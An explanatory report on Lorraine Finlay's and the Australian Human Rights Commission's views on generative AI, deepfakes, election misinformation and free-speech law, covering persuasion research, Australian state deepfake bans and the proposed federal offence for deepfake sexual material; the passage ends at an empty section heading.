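# Lorraine Finlay on AI, deepfakes, misinformation and democracy

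## Finlay's office, the sources for her views and the legal test she applies

Lorraine Finlay is an Australian lawyer who served as the country's Human Rights Commissioner from November 2021 to November 2026. From 2023 she warned publicly about generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) and the harm that cheap, convincing fakes could do to public debate. In the same years the Australian government drafted two versions of a law against online misinformation, one of the main laws meant to deal with such fakes. Finlay opposed both versions because she thought they protected free speech too little.

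### The Commission and the Commissioner

Finlay's employer was the Australian Human Rights Commission ("the Commission"), a statutory authority under a 1986 Act. The government funds it but does not direct it. A job advertisement, the Attorney-General's Department's *National Children's Commissioner*, lists among its functions public education about human rights and inquiries into human rights issues of national importance. The Commission also takes complaints under federal discrimination law and tries to settle them by conciliation, but it cannot impose a result. In 1995 the High Court, in *Brandy v Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission* (the body's earlier name), struck down a scheme that gave its rulings the force of court orders. On deepfakes and misinformation, the Commission can only advise. It can tell a Senate committee that a bill is badly drafted, for example, but the Senate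 can ignore that advice.

Besides a president, the Australian Human Rights Commission has separate commissioners for race, sex, age, disability, children, and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander social justice. The Human Rights Commissioner conventionally takes the rights that these specialists do not cover, as the Perth news site OUTinPerth explained in its coverage of Finlay's appointment. According to the Commission's profile page, *Human Rights Commissioner*, Finlay had particular responsibility for freedoms such as speech, religion, movement and association. She also led the Commission's work on technology, modern slavery, emergency responses, business, and asylum seekers and refugees. The convention probably explains why one office covers both free speech and technology, since neither subject belongs to any one group of people. The technology work began before Finlay's term. Under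 her predecessor, Edward Santow, the Commission published a paper on algorithmic bias in 2020 and a final report on technology in 2021.

Finlay worked as a state prosecutor and at the High Court before teaching law for over a decade, including criminal, constitutional and international human rights law at Murdoch University in Perth. She joined the Commission from Australia's mission to ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, where she worked on human trafficking.

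Her term began on 22 November 2021, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commission welcomes appointment of Human Rights Commissioner*. Some rights advocates objected to her appointment, citing her writing on religious freedom and her links to the Liberal Party, the centre-right party then in government. She still signed as Commissioner on 16 July 2026, so her published work on AI from May 2023 to that date comes from her time in office. On 10 November 2026, Watson (2026) reported in *Dr Lorraine Finlay to leave Human Rights Commission* that Finlay would leave after completing her five years. A 2022 change to the law caps any commissioner's total service at seven years, so she could not serve a second full term. Watson named no successor, and no headline in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Media releases* up to mid-November mentions one. Finlay is therefore the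 former Commissioner as of December 2026, and her successor's name does not seem to be public.

### Her words and the Commission's

Readers can easily confuse Finlay's views with the Commission's and credit her with views she may not hold.

Finlay's signed newspaper articles and speeches are the best evidence of her own arguments, but they are short and written for the general public. A newspaper column has little room for exceptions or the legal reasoning behind a conclusion, so if she leaves a point out, that is weak evidence of what she thinks about it.

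The Commission's submissions to government departments and parliamentary committees are slower, more careful documents, with numbered paragraphs and endnotes, that set out the Commission's legal position. Since Finlay led the technology work, she very likely contributed a lot to the submissions on AI, but they do not prove her personal view, which can differ from the Commission's. Watson reported one such difference, on an unrelated subject, that emerged at Senate hearings in 2026. Finlay had supported an exemption from the Sex Discrimination Act that would have let a lesbian group hold events excluding transgender people, and the other commissioners then in office had opposed it.

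Evidence to parliamentary committees falls between the two. Senators can press a witness on a point that a column skips, and the transcript records the answer. But the witness answers on the spot and normally appears for the institution, so it takes care to tell when she is giving her own opinion.

The main documents run from 2023 to 2026. Finlay signed the May 2023 article, and everything else here came out in the Commission's name.

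- Early 2023: a submission to a Senate inquiry into foreign interference through social media.
- May 2023: Finlay's article on "weaponised" AI.
- 26 July 2023: the Australian Human Rights Commission's *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a submission on AI regulation.
- 18 August 2023: the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Finding balance* (2023), a submission on the first version of the misinformation bill.
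- 15 May 2024: the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Adopting AI in Australia* (2024), a submission to a Senate committee on AI.
- 7 August 2024: the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Criminalising deepfake sexual material* (2024), the web page for its submission on a criminal law bill.
- 4 October 2024: the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), a submission on proposed mandatory rules for AI.
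- November 2026: a report on synthetic media, which Watson (2026), in *Human Rights Commission concerned over A.I deepfakes*, covered in the same month that he reported Finlay's departure.

### Misinformation, disinformation and deepfakes

In its May 2024 submission, the Commission took its definitions from two other public bodies. Its definitions of misinformation and disinformation came from the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce, a group of federal agencies that deals with threats to elections. The taskforce defines misinformation as false information that someone spreads through ignorance, error or mistake, without meaning to deceive, and disinformation as information that its author knows to be false and designs to mislead people, sway public opinion or obscure the truth.

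The difference lies in the speaker's state of mind, so the same false post can be both. Suppose a man posts an invented story that a polling place has closed, and his neighbour believes it and shares it. The man has spread disinformation and the neighbour misinformation, though the words are the same. Nobody can tell the two apart from the text alone, which makes the distinction hard to apply for any regulator or platform that has to sort thousands of posts.

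Both definitions are fairly narrow because they require the information to be false. The first version of the misinformation bill also covered information that was "misleading or deceptive", and the Commission pointed out this difference in August 2023. It also quoted the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert who reports to the UN, as saying that no definition of disinformation is universally accepted.

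The Commission took its definition of a deepfake from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. Under that definition, a deepfake is a digital photo, video or sound file of a real person that someone has edited into an extremely realistic but false depiction of that person doing or saying something they did not do or say. The definition does not depend on intent, so a comedian's convincing fake of a prime minister is a deepfake even if the comedian tells everyone it is a joke, though it would then not be disinformation.

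The wording refers to editing, which suggests a doctored original, but generative AI can build a credible fake from a single image or from words alone, as the Commission noted in its submission on deepfake sexual material. The wording also requires a real person, yet the May 2024 submission uses "deepfake" for a fabricated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which faked an event rather than a person. In ordinary use, the word has spread to any realistic AI fake. A criminal offence that relied on the term would need to define it more tightly.

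### The Article 19 test

To judge whether a law on false information goes too far, the Commission starts from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that Australia ratified in 1980. Article 19 gives everyone a right to freedom of expression but allows governments to limit it on conditions. The Commission set out those conditions in August 2023, and they can be read as four steps.

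First, the limit must be set out in law, not just imposed by an official, and the law must be clear enough for people to tell what it forbids. The Commission quoted the Special Rapporteur's warning that vague laws which give officials too much discretion lead to arbitrary decisions and do not comply with the Article.

Second, the limit must serve one of five aims: respect for the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Because truth is not among them, a government can restrict a false statement only by connecting the falsehood to one of these aims. The Commission cited an international standard that rejects general bans on "false news" and on information that is not "objective".

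Third, the limit must be necessary to achieve that aim. A new prohibition is hard to justify if a correction, a warning label or an existing law would be enough.

Fourth, it must be proportionate, and no more restrictive than the aim requires. A government may need a law to deal with a real problem and still write one that covers far too much.

All four rest on the principle that the government must justify a limit on expression, rather than the speaker having to justify speaking. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, says that free expression is the norm and restriction the exception, and that a government may not reverse them.

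Suppose a state parliament makes it a crime to post "misleading" claims about drinking water. The rule is in a statute, but "misleading" is not defined, so it may well fail the first step. It does well at the second, since public health is on the list. At the third, the government would have to explain why prompt public notices from the water authority are not enough. The rule fails the fourth step badly, because it would apply to a resident who complains that the water tastes of metal but is wrong about the cause.

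Now suppose parliament rewrites the law so that the crime is to tell people tap water is safe, knowing that it is not, while an official notice to boil water is in force. Most of the objections no longer apply, because the new rule is clear, covers a short period and a specific danger, and does not punish people who complain honestly. People could still argue about whether it is necessary. The third and fourth steps call for judgement, so two careful lawyers who agree on the test can still disagree about whether a particular law passes it.

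### Privacy and security of the person

The phrase "rights of others" in the second step lets the rest of the covenant into the argument. Two other articles matter for deepfakes.

Article 17 prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence, and unlawful attacks on their honour and reputation. It also entitles people to legal protection against both, which is important because most people who make a deepfake of someone are private individuals, not officials. In General Comment 16, from 1988, the Human Rights Committee interpreted the Article as requiring states to protect people from interference by private parties as well as by the state.

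Article 9 protects liberty and security of person. Most of its text concerns arrest and detention, but the word "security" links it to deepfakes. In General Comment 35, from 2014, the Committee explained security as freedom from injury to the body and the mind, and said that states should also protect people from foreseeable threats by private actors. Someone who argues that a deepfake violates this right has to show serious harm or a threat of it. Embarrassment may not be enough, and the privacy argument is usually more direct.

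Article 19 mostly restricts what a government can do, while these two can require it to act. A law against deepfake sexual material, the subject of the Commission's August 2024 submission, limits expression to protect the person shown, so its supporters and opponents can both cite the same treaty.

### The implied freedom of political communication

Australian courts cannot strike down a federal law for breaching the covenant. Australia had no national human rights act when the Commission wrote its guardrails submission in October 2024. The covenant works mainly through Parliament. Under the Human Rights (Parliamentary Scrutiny) Act 2011, whoever introduces a bill must table a statement on whether it is compatible with the covenant and six other treaties. Parliament can still pass a bill if it concludes that the bill breaches Article 19.

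The Constitution contains no general guarantee of free speech, but it does supply one enforceable limit, an implied freedom of political communication. The High Court derived this freedom in two 1992 cases, *Australian Capital Television v Commonwealth* and *Nationwide News v Wills*, from the requirement that the people directly choose the members of both houses of Parliament. It reasoned that voters cannot make a real choice unless they can communicate about government and politics. In *Lange v Australian Broadcasting Corporation* (1997), the Court made clear that the freedom restricts what lawmakers may do and gives individuals no right.

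The distinction changes what a person can do in court. Under the first version of the invented rule, the resident prosecuted for complaining about her water could argue that the rule is invalid because it burdens political communication without adequate justification. If she won, the prosecution would fail. She could not claim damages for a violation of her freedom of speech, or use the implied freedom against a social media company that deleted her post, since the company is not a lawmaker. If her post had been about a film, with no connection to government or politics, the freedom would not help her.

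In *Comcare v Banerji* (2019), the High Court considered the effect of public service rules on political communication in general, rather than on Michaela Banerji's own speech. The immigration department had dismissed Banerji, a public servant, over anonymous tweets that criticised the department and its policies. She relied on the implied freedom and lost because the court found the burden on political communication justified.

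The courts' test for the implied freedom resembles the Article 19 test. Judges ask whether a law burdens political communication, whether its purpose is compatible with representative government, and whether the burden is proportionate to that purpose. A badly drafted misinformation law could fail both tests for much the same reasons. Article 19 is an individual right and covers far more kinds of speech than the implied freedom. But in Australia it is chiefly useful for making a case to Parliament, whereas courts can strike down a statute that breaches the implied freedom.

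## What Finlay warned about AI and elections, and what later evidence shows

### The May 2023 article

Finlay set out her main warning in the national newspaper *The Australian* in May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. *‘Weaponised’ AI an existential threat to truth, human rights* (Finlay, 2023) takes its central image from George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which a Ministry of Truth rewrites the past to suit the ruling party. She argued that whoever controls AI could now do the same.

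Part of her argument was that generative AI makes it cheaper and easier to run disinformation campaigns, at home or from abroad. Her examples were Wolf News, a fictional outlet whose AI-generated newsreaders delivered pro-Chinese propaganda, and a deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, calling for surrender. The Zelenskyy video dates from March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so it is weak evidence of what the new chatbots had changed.

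She also thought AI could give misinformation "a veneer of objective truth". A chatbot uses the same fluent, neutral tone whether it is right or wrong, and promoters were already describing chatbots as the next kind of search engine. She noted that ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, could both write convincingly in favour of known conspiracy theories.

Finally, she worried about the people who control the systems. If people get their information from a chatbot, its owner can slant the answers or leave things out, and users may never notice. She cited China, where the internet regulator had just published draft rules requiring AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values" and new products to pass a security assessment before release. The example fits her point well, because the regulator openly demanded the slant. But draft rules only show what a government wants, and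 she had no evidence yet of the rules' effect on anyone's beliefs.

The arguments about cost and control are in tension. Cheap tools let almost anyone spread a convincing lie, but the obvious response, more official control over what AI produces, could strengthen the ministry she feared. Finlay did not work through this problem in the article, and her remedies were general. She said companies and governments should protect rights at every stage from design to use, and Australia should lead in responsible AI. She did not ask for a specific law.

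### What she added later

Her next article, in the *Newcastle Herald* on 1 July 2023, was calmer and more practical. *Australia needs to be a world leader in ethical AI* (Finlay, 2023) was mostly about privacy and discrimination, and did not mention Orwell or China. Finlay repeated her warning about cheap disinformation in almost the same words, adding that it matters especially to democracies, which rely on informed and engaged citizens. She described AI itself as "neither friend nor foe". This time she made two concrete requests, that the government appoint an AI Safety Commissioner and that businesses use human rights impact assessments, which examine how a product could affect people's rights.

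On 17 July 2024 Finlay gave the keynote at a University of Queensland event on generative AI. According to the organiser's summary, Centre for Policy Futures' *Navigating the Ethical Landscape of Generative AI* (2024), she warned of threats to human rights and democracy and called for real reforms. She then joined a panel that discussed AI-generated misinformation and deepfakes. The summary is good evidence that she was still giving the warning, though it is too short to show much about how her reasoning had developed.

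By July 2026 the subject had almost disappeared from her writing. The Prime Minister had just announced an Office of AI inside his own department and a set of Australian Standards for AI. Finlay (2026), in *Human Rights Belong at the Centre of Australia’s AI Future*, welcomed the plan but objected that human rights were missing from it. She mentioned misinformation once, in a list of harms alongside inequality, bias and loss of privacy, and did not mention elections or deepfakes. This may be because she was responding to that week's announcement. Still, her main concern in the article was who benefits from AI, who bears the risk and whether people can challenge decisions about them.

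### The Commission's examples

The Australian Human Rights Commission discussed elections in its May 2024 submission to the Senate committee on AI, arguing that AI makes persuasive, personalised content cheap to produce and that fakes are getting harder to recognise.

One of the Commission's examples was a deepfake of Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian troops to lay down their arms. It circulated on social media and appeared briefly on a Ukrainian news website, which shows that a fake can reach people through a real news outlet. The Commission did not claim that any soldier obeyed it.

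In Pakistan, someone altered a video of a candidate, Muhammad Basharat Raja, so that he seemed to tell voters to boycott the 2024 general election. The video started circulating on Facebook the day before the vote, which left little time for a denial. The Commission gave no estimate of how many people saw it or stayed at home.

In the British example, more than 100 paid video advertisements impersonating Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, ran on Meta's platforms between December 2023 and January 2024. They show that fakes of a national leader could repeatedly get through a large company's advertising system.

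The fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon is the only example with a measured effect. The Dow Jones share index fell 85 points, or 0.3%, in four minutes. This is a poor guide to elections because traders react within seconds, while voters often have days to hear a correction.

The Commission also cited the World Economic Forum, which in 2024 ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The ranking reflects what survey respondents feared, and it covers falsehoods of every kind, including the many that people produce without AI.

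The incidents prove that such things can happen, but not how often or whether they change votes. The Commission seems to have recognised this gap, because it called for more research into how common foreign synthetic content is and how it affects Australian democracy.

### How common political deepfakes are

The best collection of figures is in *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (Roth and Gotsis, 2026), from the NSW Parliament's research service. Roth and Gotsis searched the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, run by a group of university and private partners. The database held 114 political deepfakes when it opened in January 2024 and 2,201 by 20 April 2026, with cases going back to 2017.

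Part of the database's twentyfold growth must come from two more years of collecting, so it is not a twentyfold rise in deepfakes. The total is also incomplete, because the database's staff include only cases they judge socially or politically significant. Roth and Gotsis found just one Australian entry. Missing cases included a 2020 fake of the Queensland premier, Annastacia Palaszczuk, describing her state's "massive debt", and a video of Peter Dutton, then federal opposition leader, dancing in support of nuclear power.

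Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, separately counted 453 political deepfake incidents worldwide in 2025, about a quarter of all the deepfake incidents it recorded. Its monthly count of political incidents peaked at 65 in February, so it did not rise steadily through the year.

The content of the fakes matters more than their number. Roth and Gotsis describe a study in which researchers sorted 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election by whether they could deceive and whether they flattered or attacked their subject. The largest group, 43.5%, was flattering and not meant to deceive, such as one showing a politician as a superhero. Another 34.8% attacked someone in an obviously fictional or labelled scene. Together, these 78.3% worked through humour, emotion and association, much as a cartoon does. The other 21.7% were realistic enough to mislead.

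Many in the larger group would not be deepfakes under the definition the Commission adopted, which requires an "extremely realistic" depiction. Finlay warned about fiction that people take for fact. On this evidence, such fakes exist but are a minority of what researchers count as political deepfakes.

### The 2024 and 2025 elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024. The Australian Electoral Commission's *AI & elections*, a guide for voters, reports false candidate videos and misleading robocalls in some of these elections, but no evidence that AI had determined a result. A spokesperson for the commission told Information Age that it knew of few cases in which AI had "genuinely fooled a voter", and that too much attention to the perceived risks could itself damage trust in democracy.

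"No evidence that it determined a result" is an easy standard to meet, because a fake could move a few hundred votes undetected, and that might be enough in a marginal seat. A fake could also do harm without changing the winner. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, deepfake news reports showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She complained to the platforms and the electoral commission, and she won, but she had to spend part of the last days of her campaign telling people she was still in the race.

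In October 2024 the Senate committee thought it nearly certain that Australia's next federal election would attract similar disinformation, and it did, though on a smaller scale than many people feared. Two days before the May 2025 vote, RMIT Information Integrity Hub's *The Repost #1* (2025) quoted a deepfake researcher who had seen fewer deepfakes than he expected. In a University of Melbourne monitoring project, volunteers had flagged only 5% of the posts they reviewed as "altered media", a category that includes more than deepfakes. Known cases included a fake recording of the US podcaster Joe Rogan disparaging the foreign minister, Penny Wong, and a video of Dutton promising in Mandarin to abolish the Aboriginal flag. Both main parties also posted deepfakes of their opponents.

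The Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026) announced a study in which volunteers in key electorates installed software on their phones that recorded the advertisements they saw, more than 22,000 in all. This is a better method than waiting for complaints. Political advertising was a small share of the total, and third-party groups dominated it, many of them posing as grassroots organisations while obscuring who paid for them. The researchers found misleading claims from both major parties, particularly about the cost of living. They also detected scams and impersonation, and raised concerns about deepfake-style content, but their announcement gives no count of deepfakes. In this study, the old problems of hidden funding and selective claims look larger than the problem Finlay described.

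Other evidence is harder to use. In *Unpacking election misinformation*, a survey of Australians after the 2025 vote, most respondents reported encountering some misinformation, but the question was not specific to AI. The Nightly's *Federal election* covered a company's report on networks of fake accounts that used AI images to attack Dutton, but the company could not tell who ran the networks.

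This uncertainty about authorship weakens much of the evidence on foreign interference. The Commission expected AI to let foreign governments interfere cheaply, without the building full of paid trolls they once needed, and Australia's Department of Home Affairs gave the Senate committee a similar warning. But a foreign account may not belong to a foreign government. In a passage about people who post political deepfakes for advertising money, Roth and Gotsis cite a March 2026 ABC News report on foreign Facebook accounts that used AI fakes of Senator Pauline Hanson.

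The public believes political deepfakes have spread more than the counts show. In an Adobe survey of 1,010 Australians in March 2025, 77% thought that political deepfakes had increased over the previous three months. This suspicion is itself harmful because politicians can more easily dismiss real recordings of themselves as fake. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend", and a campaign that warns people to doubt what they see could increase it.

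### What the experiments found

Experiments can isolate an effect that is hard to detect among the many other influences on an election. They support Finlay's claims about falsehood more strongly than the election record does.

Her point about conspiracy theories has held up well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory, and participants' beliefs moved substantially in that direction. Participants rated the chatbot as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy than when it debunked it, which is close to the "veneer" that Finlay had in mind. But a later correction reversed the effect on belief, telling the chatbot to use only accurate information greatly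 weakened that effect, and one model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every time. How dangerous a chatbot is therefore depends heavily on how its developer sets it up.

AI can also be more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 text conversations. AI moved people's views on British policy issues 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. This seems to be mainly because AI wrote more, with 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it vanished. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell accurate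 claims from inaccurate ones.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) likewise found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI changed political behaviour as well as opinions.

These effects fade, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the shift in opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and their conversations lasted about 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long.

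Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closest to testing Finlay's fear of a system with a hidden slant. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. Because chatbots cannot make people have openly persuasive conversations, the researchers think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

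This is reassuring about one biased chatbot in a country with many sources of information, but less so about China, where the same rules would apply to every public chatbot, for years and on every subject. The experiment also didn't test censorship, where the user never sees the missing fact. Hackenburg and colleagues share part of Finlay's concern. They warn that the companies behind persuasive AI could gain power by choosing which positions their models will produce arguments for.

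None of this measures the effect of a fake video, but Roth and Gotsis report a 2025 experiment in which deepfakes suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged innocent politicians' reputations. Fact-checking by journalists greatly reduced or removed the damage.

There is still a large gap between AI's persuasiveness in experiments and its observed effect on elections. Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that if superhuman persuasion worked outside studies, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can buy it. Simon, who studies AI's social effects at Oxford, also thinks that real-world influence may be harder to achieve than persuasion in a conversation (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, 2026). That seems the best reading of the evidence so far, though a small or well-hidden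 effect would be easy to miss.

### Watermarks and the Commission's other remedies

The Commission's May 2024 submission recommended watermarks for AI-generated content "as a priority". A watermark can be a visible label or a hidden signal that only software can read. In its October 2024 interim report, *Impacts of AI on Democracy*, the Australian Senate committee quoted this recommendation and listed Finlay's testimony among the evidence for requiring watermarks.

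Other witnesses described the limits of watermarks. A determined person can remove a watermark, forge one, or use a tool that never adds one. Hidden marks don't help a voter scrolling past a video unless the platform checks for them and displays a warning. More basically, a watermark shows where content came from, not whether it is true. A misleading party advertisement filmed with a camera would have no mark, even though an honest one made with AI would. Watermarks probably help most with people who are not trying very hard to deceive.

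The committee recommended voluntary watermarking codes before the 2025 election, although it doubted that voluntary measures would be enough in the long run. It also wanted better public education about AI and a review of stronger options, including a ban on political deepfakes during election periods.

The Commission had asked the government to treat deepfakes as a "high-risk" use of AI, subject to mandatory safeguards, particularly when they are used in pornography or to try to influence democratic processes. The committee made a similar recommendation, but it applied the planned safeguards to AI systems used in electoral or political settings rather than to deepfakes themselves. Depending on its wording, such a rule might not cover a general image generator, even though someone could use one to make an electoral deepfake.

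The committee's five recommendations do not include the Commission's proposal for a national AI Commissioner, an independent statutory office. The Commission had proposed the office mainly to help organisations deal with biased or over-trusted automated decisions, rather than to protect elections. The Office of AI that the Prime Minister announced in 2026 is a less independent substitute because it is part of his department.

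Finlay's evidence at a hearing on 20 May 2024 was more cautious than the written list of remedies. She told the senators that any law against disinformation needed precise definitions, so that it did not unduly burden free expression, and enough transparency for citizens to see how officials were applying it. The committee was similarly cautious and warned against a rushed ban. There was also no obvious body to enforce one. Tom Rogers, then head of the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), said that judging the truth of political claims would risk "ruining the AEC's neutrality".

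### The South Australian and NSW bans

Federal law still allows most political deepfakes. The Electoral Act requires campaign material to identify who authorised it and prohibits misleading people about how to cast a vote. A deepfake of a candidate confessing to a crime could comply with both rules. In November 2024 the government introduced a bill against materially misleading depictions of candidates, with an exclusion for satire, but it lapsed in March 2025 without debate.

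South Australia and NSW have already legislated. In 2024 South Australia banned AI-generated electoral advertisements that show a real person doing something they did not do, with fines of up to $5,000 for individuals and $10,000 for organisations. NSW created two offences in March 2026, as Roth and Gotsis explain. The first is publishing AI-generated electoral material during an election period that shows a real person doing something they did not do, without that person's written consent. The second is publishing realistic images of invented people, places or events without a label. An individual who commits the first offence faces up to six months in prison, a fine of $6,600, or both. Cartoons and animated drawings are exempt, and people have a defence if they had no part in deciding the content and could not reasonably have known that it broke the law.

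The NSW opposition argued that the offences breached the implied freedom of political communication and proposed a defence of substantial truth or fair comment. The government rejected the proposal, insisting that the law was already targeted and would not suppress satire or robust debate.

The opposition has a point about the first offence, which does not require anyone to be deceived. Its wording seems to cover a comedian's AI video of the premier riding a dinosaur through a hospital, if the video could influence a vote and the premier has not consented. Writing "AI parody" across the video would not exempt it, although labels are enough for invented people under the second offence. Most of the 70 American deepfakes were also non-deceptive. The NSW definitions are fairly precise, as Finlay had asked of any such law, but the first offence could still cover too much.

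A defence of truth would be an awkward fix, since a deepfake by definition shows something that did not happen. In the *UNSW Law Journal* in 2021, Andrew Ray suggested a neater one that would punish only altered images that are materially inaccurate or misleading about electoral matters, and would protect labelled comedy, satire and education. The government's best answer is that its ban lasts only for the election period and leaves people free to make the same joke in a cartoon or a speech. A court would have to decide whether that is enough. The 2027 state election will be the first in NSW under the new rules.

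## The Commission's case for criminalising deepfake sexual material

The Australian Human Rights Commission mostly asked for labels and safeguards on election deepfakes, but it supported long prison sentences for sexual deepfakes. It set out this position in July 2024 in *The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill 2024*, a submission to the Senate's legal affairs committee. The cover is dated 18 July 2023, which must be a mistake, because the government introduced the bill in June 2024.

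The submission does not mention Finlay, so its views are those of the Australian Human Rights Commission. The only commissioner it names is Anne Hollonds, who was responsible for children's rights. The Commission's website lists the submission under "Sex and gender".

### The gap in the law

The Online Safety Act 2021 already allowed a court to fine someone up to 500 penalty units ($156,500 at the time) for posting an intimate image without consent, even a fake one. The Commission pointed out that litigation is expensive and that some offenders cannot pay.

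The same Act allows the eSafety Commissioner to order the removal of an image, normally within 24 hours. The Commission reported a 90% success rate for takedown requests, citing a legal magazine. Parliament of Australia's *Key Issues*, the main chapter of the committee's report, quotes the eSafety Commissioner's evidence that informal action worked in over 80% of cases. Either rate is good, but by the time an image is removed, people have seen it and may have saved it. The Commission added that takedowns may deter people less than a more proactive approach would.

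The Commission described state and territory criminal laws as a "patchwork". Most banned sharing intimate images, but not all explicitly covered altered images.

The submission doesn't mention the gap in the law that prompted the bill. The federal Criminal Code already made it an offence to send "private sexual material" in a menacing, harassing or offensive way, but the material had to show someone in circumstances where a reasonable person would expect privacy. Federal prosecutors thought this excluded many deepfakes. They reasoned that if someone pasted a woman's face from an ordinary photo onto a public pornographic video, she had no expectation of privacy in the picture of her face.

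The committee's deputy chair, opposition senator Paul Scarr, disagreed in *Additional Comments by Senator Paul Scarr*. The explanatory memorandum for the earlier law, passed in 2018, gave almost exactly this example of what the law would cover. Scarr thought a small amendment could have removed any doubt. He may have been right about the old law, but prosecutors were reluctant to rely on it, and victims would have had to wait for a test case.

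### What the bill proposed

The bill replaced the privacy requirement with a test of consent. According to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction* (2024), a person would commit an offence by using a phone or internet service to transmit sexual material of someone who is, or appears to be, an adult. The sender must know that the person shown does not consent, or be reckless about it. Giving no thought to consent counts as recklessness. The offence covers genuine material as well as material edited by hand or created by AI. The maximum penalty is six years in prison.

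The maximum rises to seven years if the sender also created or altered the material. It also rises to seven if courts have already made three or more civil penalty orders against the sender under the Online Safety Act, for posting intimate images without consent or ignoring certain removal notices.

The offence has four exceptions. It does not apply to material sent to help enforce the law or investigate a breach of it, for court or tribunal proceedings, or for a genuine medical or scientific purpose. It also does not apply if a reasonable person would consider the transmission acceptable, given factors such as the content, the circumstances, the vulnerability of the person shown, the effect on their privacy and their relationship with the sender. A defendant who relies on an exception must point to some evidence for it.

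### The Commission's three recommendations

The Commission supported the new offences and the penalties, noting that judges could impose less than the maximum. It also asked the government to lower the threshold from three civil penalty orders to one, make it a crime to create or alter sexual material without consent even if nobody shares it, and provide education and training for the public, police and judges.

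Suppose a man uses an app to make a sexual deepfake of an adult colleague, knowing she would never agree to it. The table shows the maximum penalty he would face at each step. The last row adds a friend who did not help make the image but has one earlier penalty order against him.

| Conduct | Under the bill | With the Commission's changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The man makes the image and keeps it | No offence | Guilty of a new creation offence (the Commission suggested no maximum) |
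| He posts it online | Seven years, because he made it | Seven years, and possibly a separate charge for making it |
| A court makes one civil penalty order against him, and he posts it again | Seven years, because he made it | Seven years, because he made it or because of the earlier order |
| His friend reposts it | Six years | Seven years |

Reducing the threshold does not change the man's maximum sentence, because he made the image himself. It affects only people who share real images or other people's fakes. Few of these people would have an order against them, because the eSafety Commissioner usually resolves complaints without going to court. She told the senators she did not know of anyone who had offended more than three times. The Commission worried that victims would suffer repeated abuse before the higher penalty applied. That is a fair objection to a threshold of three, but a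 threshold of one would rarely trigger the higher penalty either.

The creation offence is the important proposal, because it would make a crime of something that was legal under the bill.

### Should making an image be a crime?

The Commission argued that making the image violates the woman shown, even if the maker keeps it for himself, and that criminalising it could help change attitudes. Clare McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak, who also made a submission to the committee, compared making such images to voyeurism. Secretly filming someone in a changing room is a crime even if she never finds out and the film never leaves the camera.

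The comparison is good but imperfect, because a voyeur intrudes on a real private moment, whereas the maker of a deepfake may start with a photo that his victim published herself. Police would also have to search private devices to find images that nobody had shared, which affects the device owner's right to privacy. The Commission did not discuss this. But a realistic file can leak or be used as a threat within seconds, and a law that covers only transmission protects the victim only after she has lost control of it. On balance, the case for an offence seems strong for realistic images of real people and weaker for crude drawings or written fantasies.

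The Commission raised two practical cautions about a creation offence. Article 15 of the international covenant forbids punishing people for something that was not a crime when they did it, so the offence could only apply to images made after it began. It may also be hard to prove when someone made a file. The bill largely avoided this problem because it applied to old images only if someone sent them after the law started.

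A bigger obstacle is the Constitution, which the submission does not mention. The federal Parliament has no general power to make criminal law. It can regulate phone and internet services, which is why the bill deals with transmission. The Attorney-General's Department told the committee that states and territories usually handle offences that involve only creating the material. Other witnesses thought there were ways around this. Michael Bradley argued that making AI images would involve an internet service anyway. That argument works for an online app but less well for a model that runs entirely on someone's own computer. Jonathan Clough, a law professor, suggested relying on Australia's treaty obligations, or banning access to such material instead.

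The Commission modelled the new offence on a Victorian law against producing child abuse material, which a state parliament can pass without these difficulties. It overlooked a closer Victorian model, a 2023 law that made it a crime to produce an intimate image of an adult contrary to community standards. Go To Court, a law firm, lists Victoria and Western Australia as having separate offences for creating AI-generated intimate images without consent.

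### The evidence on who is harmed

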